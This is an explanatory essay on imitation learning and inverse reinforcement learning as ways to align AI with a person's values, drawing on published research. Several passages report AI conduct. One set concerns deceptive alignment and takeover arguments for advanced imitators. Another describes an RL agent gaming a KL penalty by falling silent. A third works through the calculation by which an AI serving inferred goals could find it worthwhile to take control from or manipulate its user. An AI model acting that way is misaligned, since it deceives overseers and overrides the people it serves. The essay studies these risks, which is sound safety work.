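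With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the clones reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the car has briefly strayed from its lane, the person can steer back, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the car has gone over a cliff, the person can't recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that in the worst case no method of querying an expert improves on cloning.

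DAgger has another weakness when the target is a person's values. The person is only imagining the choice she is asked about, and, as in the mouse experiment, people may act differently when they actually face it. A clone corrected by her answers would combine what she does in familiar situations with what she says she would do in unfamiliar ones.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed as runs get longer. Foster and colleagues show that this is often too pessimistic. If the same rule governs every step, longer recordings also contain more examples of the rule, so the error rate can fall. They prove that a clone trained with the logarithmic formula above falls short of the demonstrator by at most

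8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, R is the most that a run can be worth, |Π| is the number of policies the system chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 runs, 1,000 candidate policies and a 5% chance of failure, the clone loses at most about 8.5% of R. The formula does not include the length of the run, T. If only arriving safely counts, R stays the same however long the run is. If every step counts equally, R and the loss grow in proportion to T, not T².

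The proof is about whole runs, not single steps. A clone loses no reward unless it departs from the demonstrator's behaviour at some point in a run, and it can then lose at most the total reward for that run. Until the first departure, both follow the same path, so the probability of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. To limit the clone's expected loss, it is therefore enough to know how often the clone would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in the demonstrator's own runs.

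The guarantee requires a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a set of candidate policies that includes her exact policy. Foster and colleagues' experiments met the second condition because the demonstrators were neural networks and the clones had the same architecture. Clones that controlled a simulated walker or played the Atari game Beamrider did no worse on longer runs. However, clones that had to close strings of brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings, because these require a more complex policy.

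People meet neither condition. The news reader opens the headline on four evenings out of five, and nobody can be sure that any set of candidate policies contains hers. Foster and colleagues prove that when demonstrators act partly at random and every step counts, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of their length, unless single actions make little difference to what follows. The same quadratic growth can also return when the set of policies only approximates the demonstrator. Cloning therefore looks much better for copying a consistent machine than for copying a person.

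### The right action for the wrong reason

A clone can also predict the person's recorded actions well by relying on the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues describe a cloned driver whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian. A clone that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the first clone's error causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion.

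They produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the clone's input. With this extra information, the clone either needed many more demonstrations or failed to learn the task at all. In Pong, the clone became better at predicting recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared clones with and without access to the car's past positions.

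| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The clones that predicted the driver better had about twice as many collisions. The ranges around the collision figures are wide and overlap, but these clones also did worse on the other measures of driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for cases where a clone repeats the previous action. A clone of the news reader could easily have this problem. In her logs, the best sign that she will open another headline may be that she has just opened one. She stops when she gets tired, but the logs don't record tiredness, so a clone left to run by itself might keep opening headlines indefinitely.

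De Haan and colleagues address this by training a single network to act on any subset of the available cues, then asking the expert about the situations where different subsets lead to the most disagreement over what to do. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, remove misleading cues without asking an expert, by varying the state in which the system starts. They tested this on two simple control systems. Varying the starting state of a person's life is much harder, so an AI imitating a person usually has to ask her which cues matter or guess.

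### Copying mistakes and weakness of will

Better data and better cues make a clone more like the person, including in ways she regrets, because the formula for cloning rewards the clone for matching her actions whether or not she was glad of them afterwards. A faithful clone of the woman who sets a limit on Sunday and overrides it on Monday would also set the limit and then override it.

Training an AI to always take a person's most probable action removes her rare mistakes but makes her bad habits worse. If a careful bookkeeper enters a wrong figure 1% of the time, the AI leaves those errors out. But if a person reading the news opens the angry headline on 80% of evenings, the AI opens it every evening. Training the AI only on mornings when she has slept well might give better results, but whoever picks those mornings is deciding which of her actions express her values.

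Imitating a person faithfully is also demanding. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of whether imitating people could be a safe route to powerful AI, a critic argues that an imitator has to model a person's quirks in detail, including biases unrelated to her values. An AI with its own goal could ignore most of these, so dangerous AI might be built before safe imitators. The reply is that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will be in, whereas an AI that plans must also model how they would respond to plans it never carries out.

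### Would an advanced imitator be dangerous?

An AI that copies a person's faults is at least no worse than that person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue similarly that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, and an advanced one should get close.

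They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They think regulators will have to restrict such agents and should not delay this by also placing heavy burdens on imitators.

Compounding errors and causal confusion make a clone depart from the person, but this doesn't seem to undermine the argument. Both tend to produce incompetence, and taking over the world would require a long series of skilful actions. An imitator that drives into a ditch could hurt its passengers, but a threat to humanity would need something inside the imitator that was skilful and had aims of its own.

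### The actress argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, thinks that training an AI to imitate a person could produce one that acts like her without sharing any of her feelings or aims. An actress can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and she may need skills that no drunk has. Similarly, an AI may have to be cleverer than a person to predict everything she will say, but people would see only the character it plays.

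The mind behind an imitation can differ from the person it imitates without being dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct two of Yudkowsky's arguments for how that hidden mind might come to act on its own aims. The first, from 2008, is that predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to, and some part of the system would make these decisions with the aim of predicting accurately. Since almost any aim is easier to achieve with all of humanity's resources, that part would try to seize them.

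Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a short-term aim, and that the part in question has no reason to predict that its actions will affect the outside world. To choose actions, it needs a model of what they lead to. In one model, its actions influence a calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In another, they also change a physical computer on Earth, and through it everything else. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, but the first is much simpler. The system may have a lot of information about Earth and still treat it as something to predict, not something it can change.

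Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that an AI that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be able to do that reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter accept that the AI would have this ability, but not that the ability would take control. A planning routine needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and it outputs only a plan. A plan to get computers manufactured by sending emails produces no computers unless something sends the emails. The routine also would not need to plan more ruthlessly than the person it simulates.

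In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised the worry that an AI might develop an aim of its own during training, imitate well so that training doesn't change that aim, and act on it once in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that such an AI must contain one part that computes what the human would do and a scheming part that merely approves the result. A part that always approves adds nothing useful, so further training should gradually remove it or put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

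*Just Imitate Humans?* suggests that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns to plan as people do, with their limits and bad habits. In between, it could go through a dangerous period of planning well for aims that no human has.

Cohen and Hutter's replies make particular routes to catastrophe look less likely, but they rest on judgments about which models are simplest and what training removes. Nobody can yet check these judgments on the kind of imitator Cohen and Hutter discuss. The actress argument is stronger as a point about values, because even a performance that never leaves the script doesn't prove that the actress shares the character's values. Similarly, the braking clone matched the driver until it met a situation where the light and the pedestrian required different actions.

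### People with unprecedented power

Another objection to copying a person is that perhaps no human has ever gained total control over humanity because no human has been able to. A woman who inherits €10 million and puts it in an index fund never had the chance to take such control. Her records are therefore little evidence of what she would do with that chance, and nobody can collect records that would show it. Some participants in *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly worry that people are unsafe in extreme circumstances.

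This is the most severe form of distribution shift, and using imitators could itself cause it. The opening post of that discussion proposes running very many imitators, much faster than human thought, to prevent others from building dangerous AI, and no human has ever been in charge of anything like that.

Cohen and Hutter's second premise partly answers this, because it concerns people who already have total control. Hardly any of them would want humanity to die out, if only because their family and friends would die too. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, the proposal's defender adds that an imitator would have to imitate people extremely badly to be indifferent to human life. Operators could also keep control by giving imitators tasks that people can do and good reasons to do them.

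These replies work much better against extinction than against tyranny. A tyrant needs subjects, so someone who would seize power and abuse it might still refuse to let humanity die out, and a faithful imitator of that person would do the same. The argument that an imitator would gain power slowly because people normally do has the same weakness as the original premise, which is that people may gain it slowly only because they can't do it faster.

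### Keeping a stronger agent close to a person

A pure imitator also has limited uses, because it aims to do only what the person would do. Developers who want more than this often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. They first train a language model to imitate human text, then train it to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from doing anything a human would not, even if the reward is slightly wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail when the agent stays close to a learned model of a trusted person rather than to the person herself.

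The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the agent's policy π with a base policy β:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / β(a))

If an agent is certain to take an action to which the base policy β gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If β gives the action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and no finite budget allows it. The penalty would therefore work very well if β were the person, because the agent could not take any action that she would never take.

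But a model of the person has no data on her behaviour in most situations, so it gives a small probability to many things she would never do. If she never deletes her records and the model puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, an agent could delete them with that same probability and have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from her.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem would also affect an ideal reasoner that considers every possible program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each program that describes the person, another behaves identically until some new event happens, and from then on maximises the agent's reward. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well, so if the second is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's weight. An agent can then wait for the event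 and switch to maximising its reward while diverging from the reasoner's imitation by about 14 nats, however trustworthy the person is.

The agent incurs this penalty only once. After the switch, the model predicts that the simple new pattern will continue, so continuing it adds almost no further penalty. More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have found the same with road conditions.

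Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent used most of that budget at the start. With 10 nats, it shifted towards silence less successfully. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the model produces about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When comparing transcripts, the language model GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs.

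The experiment shows that an agent can incur little penalty while pushing an imitator into simple behaviour that no human would show. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal reasoner, silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earned, and nothing dangerous happened.

### Asking when unsure

The proposed remedy uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and it uses whatever probability is left over to ask her. Suppose two models disagree about whether she will accept an invitation:

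| | Accept | Decline | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| The imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If one model gave a probability of 1 to her accepting and the other gave a probability of 1 to her declining, both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always ask. It therefore asks most often in the unfamiliar situations where an ordinary clone would guess.

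In a simulated travel agency, such an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the employee it was copying. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her about 487 times on average, which was roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 simulations. Under the theory, the probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

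The imitator also fixes the problem with the KL penalty. As long as the set of models includes an accurate model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. If she would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no KL budget allows an agent to do it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

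So far, this result is mostly theoretical. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator, or a good approximation of it, at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend comparing several trained models instead where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all of them might miss the same possibility. The person also has to be available to answer the agent's questions, and the agent loses any useful abilities that go beyond what she might do. The guarantee covers only what she would never do. For example, the news reader does open angry headlines at ten at night, so the agent may open them too, and if it asks her at that hour, she will probably tell it to go ahead.

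## Inferring a person's goals from their choices

Suppose a man drives to a bakery every Saturday by a slow road. An AI trained to copy his driving would take the slow road too, and if roadworks closed it, the recordings of his past trips might not show what to do instead. An AI that inferred he wants fresh bread could find a faster road or have the bread delivered. But either change would serve him badly if he takes the slow road because it passes his mother's house.

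Inferring a person's goal has more potential than imitating them because the AI can then pursue the goal better than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that researchers often prefer inferring goals when an AI has to outperform people, work in new environments or be easy to interpret. A reward function, which describes the goal, is also usually much shorter than a policy, which describes what to do in each situation. For example, the goal of having fresh bread by nine still applies on roads the person has never driven on.

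Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. It resembles Samuelson's method of inferring a shopper's preferences from her purchases, but it deals with whole courses of action, in which people often do things only for what comes later. For example, a driver usually takes a slow road for some further reason, which the observer has to work out.

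### From choices to a reward function

The method has six steps, shown here for the news reader:

1. List the situations she can be in, the actions open to her in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.
2. Guess a reward function, such as one point for an informative article and minus two for each minute of lost sleep.
3. Work out the value of every action under that guess. The value Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, plus the expected value of what follows if she acts well from then on. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
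4. Turn the values into probabilities with a model of how she chooses.
5. Compare these probabilities with her recorded choices, and adjust the reward function until it makes those choices as probable as possible.
6. Give the AI the resulting reward function and let it plan.

Step 4 could assume that she always takes the best action, but people make mistakes. Many researchers therefore use the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

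P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b she could take. The number β describes how reliably she picks the better option, and is unrelated to the β that stood for present bias or for a base policy. At β = 0 she picks at random. If one option is worth 1 more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

Now suppose an observer knows only that someone picks A over B 73% of the time. For two options, the formula reduces to

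log(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (value of A − value of B)

The left side is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so β times the gap in value must be 1. Several combinations satisfy this.

| β | Value of A minus value of B | What the person is like | What the AI should give them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | likes A more, chooses rather noisily | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | likes A slightly more, chooses more reliably | A |
| −1 | −1 | likes B more, tends to choose what they like less | B |

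All three predict exactly 73%, so a million more choices between A and B could not distinguish them. The formula also contains only the difference between the two values, so A could be worth 1 and B 0, or A could be worth 101 and B 100. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that knowing a person's policy is not enough to recover the values themselves.

Mistaking the first row for the second does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly, provided the rest of the model is right. They also prove that the noisy-choice model identifies the best actions for anyone whose most probable action in every situation is the best one, even if their mistakes don't follow the model's formula. A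 bookkeeper who enters a wrong figure 1% of the time meets this condition.

If her reflective judgment is the standard, the news reader usually chooses the worse option. She opens the angry headline on 80% of evenings, so at β = 1 the inferred reward for opening it is log 4, or about 1.4, higher than for leaving it. An AI that maximised this reward would open it every evening.

The last row of the table is the dangerous one, and researchers exclude it by requiring β to be positive. This is a sensible assumption about how people choose, but the data can't confirm it.

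### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty goes far beyond the sign of β. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including her skill, biases and weakness of will. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. An observer who sees only her actions therefore can't rule out any reward function, and can only narrow down which planners could be paired with each one.

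Formally, let a planner p be a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. Then:

for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

With the news reader, each of the following pairings fits her logs perfectly.

| Her planner | Her reward function | What an AI serving that reward function would do |
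|---|---|---|
| always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | one point for whatever she in fact does, nothing for anything else | supply 110 minutes of what angers her |
| acts from habit and ignores rewards | zero for everything | anything at all |
| always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | minus one point for whatever she in fact does | prevent everything she does |
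| plans sensibly but is weak late at night | prefers 45 minutes with some entertainment | close the feed after 45 minutes |

Most people would accept only the last pairing, or perhaps a more modest version of the first. But the theorem assumes that the observer already knows her complete policy and can predict her perfectly, so observing her further can't favour one row over another. Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which several reward functions make the same policy optimal. Observing an agent in enough different environments resolves that ambiguity if the agent always acts optimally, but not if the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

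If an AI knows nothing about the planner, it can't even act in a way that is sure to avoid a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help to choose among the pairings that fit. They measure the simplicity of a pairing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pairing's planner on its reward function gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pairing that fits can have a much shorter program than the policy. The three absurd pairings in the table come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code.

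A sensible pairing probably takes more bits to describe than an absurd one, because it also has to record which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. If it takes 100 more bits, a rule that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit favours the absurd pairing by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

Even if the sensible pairing were the shortest, its mirror image would be almost as short. Take any planner p and reward function R, and define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

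(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who seems to want something and to be good at getting it would behave the same way if she wanted the opposite and were exactly as bad at getting that. The second explanation adds only two minus signs to the first, so we can't tell her goal from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairings are nearly as short as any, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible ones are longer. One argument concerns anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for a product. A sensible pairing would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about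 what counts as irrational, so any verdict contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't.

Someone could design a programming language in which the sensible pairing is the shortest program only if they already knew which pairing was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the habit planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains.

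It might also help to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if he had the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls, and her call fits two exactly opposite goals. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to like her, and judge from his confidence that calling will let him win a large pot.

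If Alice were a computer program, an engineer might read its code and see whether it calls when it estimates a good chance of winning or a poor one. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really stands for that. Nothing in a human brain has a label, so a scientist would need a theory of which brain activity stands for a goal and which for a belief. Interpreting even a complete map of her brain would therefore still require assumptions, though perhaps ones that are easier to agree on.

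### Why unlimited data would not be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks even this easy version of the problem is far from solved.

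An AI that perfectly predicts what a person will do can act exactly as she would, but no better. Inverse reinforcement learning can improve on her only if it includes a model of her mistakes, which determines what parts of her behaviour the AI discards and what parts it keeps. The news reader gets 45 minutes if the model treats her late-night reading as a mistake, and 110 if it treats her Sunday plans as one. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

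More data and better machine learning don't produce such a model, because they make a system's predictions more accurate, and a system that mistakes some of the woman's errors for goals, or the reverse, can predict her just as well as one that tells them apart correctly. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue for them.

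He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and it's fairly clear what counts as an error. He doubts that the same approach can work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Many of the tasks that would justify inferring goals are of this harder kind, because people do them imperfectly and would like an AI to do better.

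An error model also gives an AI grounds for overruling the person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI that serves an irrational person's inferred goals would do best by taking control away from her. It might also change her. Suppose that serving her present tastes is worth 10, and that the AI gives a 1% probability to the theory that anything she does after being manipulated still expresses what she wants. It could make her crave something cheap that it can supply in bulk. This would be worth 100 if the theory is right, and 9.9 by her present tastes if it is wrong. The expected value is

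0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.8

This is more than the 10 from leaving her alone. A small doubt about what counts as her own choice would make manipulation look worthwhile.

### Making the AI uncertain about the goal

In the methods so far, the AI watches a person, settles on a reward function and then acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows what she wants, represented by a parameter θ. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of θ. In each round, both see the situation and act, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function.

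This avoids the mistake of having the robot adopt a person's reward function as its own. A robot that did so after watching someone have coffee every morning would end up wanting coffee itself. In the game, the robot's goal is for her to get what she wants, and it learns that this includes coffee.

One of their examples shows what uncertainty contributes. A woman needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She can make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. At first the robot assigns equal probability to every value of θ.

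If the robot had to act without watching her, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Considering only her own turn, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to reason this way would see two staples, conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

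In the best solution, both sides take this into account, and she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The robot's output is then worth about 68 to her on average, compared with 50 if it doesn't watch. A robot that was certain from the start that θ is 0.5 would make 50 of each whatever she did. Because the robot is uncertain, it has a reason to watch and ask, and she has a reason to teach it.

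Teaching a task can look quite different from doing it well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid while it learns which areas are valuable. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. When a simulated teacher also visited the other good areas, the robot learned the goal more accurately and performed better afterwards across 500 randomly chosen goals.

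However, the robot is uncertain only about what she wants, and takes for granted how her wants lead to her actions. Suppose she much prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9), but her paperclip machine is jammed, so she makes two staples. A robot that doesn't know about the jam concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 of them, worth 9 to her. If it had ignored her and made 50 of each, they would have been worth 50. If it expects some noise in her choices, each further day of staples makes it more confident that she likes them, and eventually it would have little reason to ask her.

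Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. When it assumed her behaviour was random, it learned nothing from her. When it assumed her behaviour was perfect, many different goals predicted the same path, so her path could not show it which goal was hers. It did best with an assumption in between. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game that also relaxes the requirement that the human be rational. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the robot would still need some assumption about how she chooses.

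### Where the missing assumptions could come from

One approach is to build biases known from psychology into the planner, as Owain Evans and colleagues have done for short-sightedness and present bias. But choosing the wrong bias can be worse than choosing none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting to need two weeks. She works through several nights and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that explained her behaviour by present bias might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

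The right bias can make choices more informative than perfect rationality would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), reaching either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An AI that knew she was optimistic could learn her preference from her path.

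Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn a person's biases from tasks where it was given her goal, then use those biases to infer her goals in other tasks. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small mazes, some short-sighted, some overconfident or easily tempted, and half with added noise. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known goals to learn how each demonstrator planned, then used it to infer the goals in 1,000 others. They measured success by how much of the possible reward an AI would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

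| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy choices | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with no known goals, starting from near-rational planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |

Learning the biases helped, but using a neural network as the planner worsened the results. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the networks. The exact program assumes perfect planning, and its score fell to 8.7% with a noisy demonstrator.

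Shah and colleagues also removed the near-rational starting point, so the network had to learn goals and biases together. The results for the perfect demonstrator clearly illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network with a near-rational start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
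| Network with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The network that predicted the demonstrator best learned almost nothing about its goals. It also achieved the same 2.6% for all 12 kinds of demonstrator, which suggests that it had learned to predict moves without using the inferred goals at all, like the planner that acts from habit. (Several moves are often equally good, so even a perfect understanding of the goal would not predict every move.)

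All the demonstrators were computer programs, and people's goals are harder to infer. An engineer could give the news reader a known goal by paying her to find certain facts on a news site as fast as possible. But Shah and colleagues had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. The mistakes the reader makes in a paid search at noon may therefore be a poor guide to those she makes in bed at eleven. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to infer rewards from behaviour that may be suboptimal in any way. This avoids the need to describe the bias, but somebody still has to supply training examples with known rewards.

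The simplest source of further information is usually the person herself. If someone picks A 73% of the time and also says she likes A more, almost nobody would still believe that she prefers B. But her statement is also behaviour, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she means would explain it equally well. To use her statement, the AI has to assume that she is usually sincere. This seems much safer than assuming that she usually chooses well, and people can agree on rough exceptions, such as what she says to her employer.

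Statements are less conclusive when they conflict with choices. The news reader says she plans to read for 30 minutes but reads for 110. An AI that gives more weight to her calm plans than to her late-night clicks will move its estimate of what she wants towards 30, while one that assumes she states such plans out of politeness will keep its estimate near 110. Either could find passages in her messages that seem to support its estimate. Adding statements to the data is very likely to help, but somebody still has to decide which statements count and for how much.

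People make such decisions about each other all the time. A friend who watches the woman reach for her phone at midnight will probably conclude that she is hooked, not that she loves being angry. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so the friend must be relying on what they call normative assumptions, which behaviour alone can't supply. They note that different people's judgments often agree, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. An AI could learn them from examples of people judging each other, and language models have been trained on a great many.

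But people agree only partly, so somebody still has to decide whose judgment the AI should learn. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risk was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An AI might therefore treat the woman's reading as a weakness if it learned from her friends, but as diligence if it learned from her colleagues at a newspaper.

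### When the model is almost right

Each of these approaches could improve the model of how a person chooses, but none will make it perfect. It is therefore important to know whether an almost correct model leads to almost correct goals. Skalse and Abate studied this for three common models, in which people always choose the best action, follow the noisy-choice formula, or follow a variant of that formula in which they also prefer to vary their behaviour.

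Even if the model is exactly right, several reward functions usually fit. Skalse and Abate prove that this is harmless as long as the AI uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it, but that nothing guarantees good results in a new one. Suppose the news reader clicks on headlines that lead to an informative article half of the time and to a rant the other half. Her clicks show that a click is worth 1 to her on average. An article could be worth 2 and a rant nothing, or the other way round:

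½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

Both reward functions fit her behaviour on the present feed. If the AI redesigns the feed so that 90% of headlines lead to articles, a click becomes worth 1.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The AI has to know which function is right before it can decide what to change, and it can't learn this from her old clicks.

Small errors in the model can make the results much worse. The noisy-choice model tolerates a wrong value of β as long as it is positive, but the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error. None of the three models is safe against even a tiny error about how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose an article is worth 100 to the woman and a rant −98. A click is worth 1 on average if the two are equally likely, but −0.98 if the chance of an article is 49%. An AI that is wrong about the odds by one percentage point could therefore mistake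 a harmful click for a beneficial one.

A small mistake about the discount factor can also cause a large error in the inferred reward function. A reward of 95 now and a penalty of 100 at the next step cancel out for someone with a discount factor of 0.95, so her behaviour can't show whether her reward function contains them. With a discount factor of 0.94, they leave a net gain of 1 each time. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. On their error scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 is the maximum. However small the mistake about outcomes or discounting, they can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

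These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how often they occur. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in a person's observed behaviour can lead to a large error, but their proof relies on people who hardly care either way. If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time, a small error in the count can reverse her apparent preference, but the mistake will matter little to her. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models did lead to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychology is therefore likely to help in practice, though it can't provide a guarantee.

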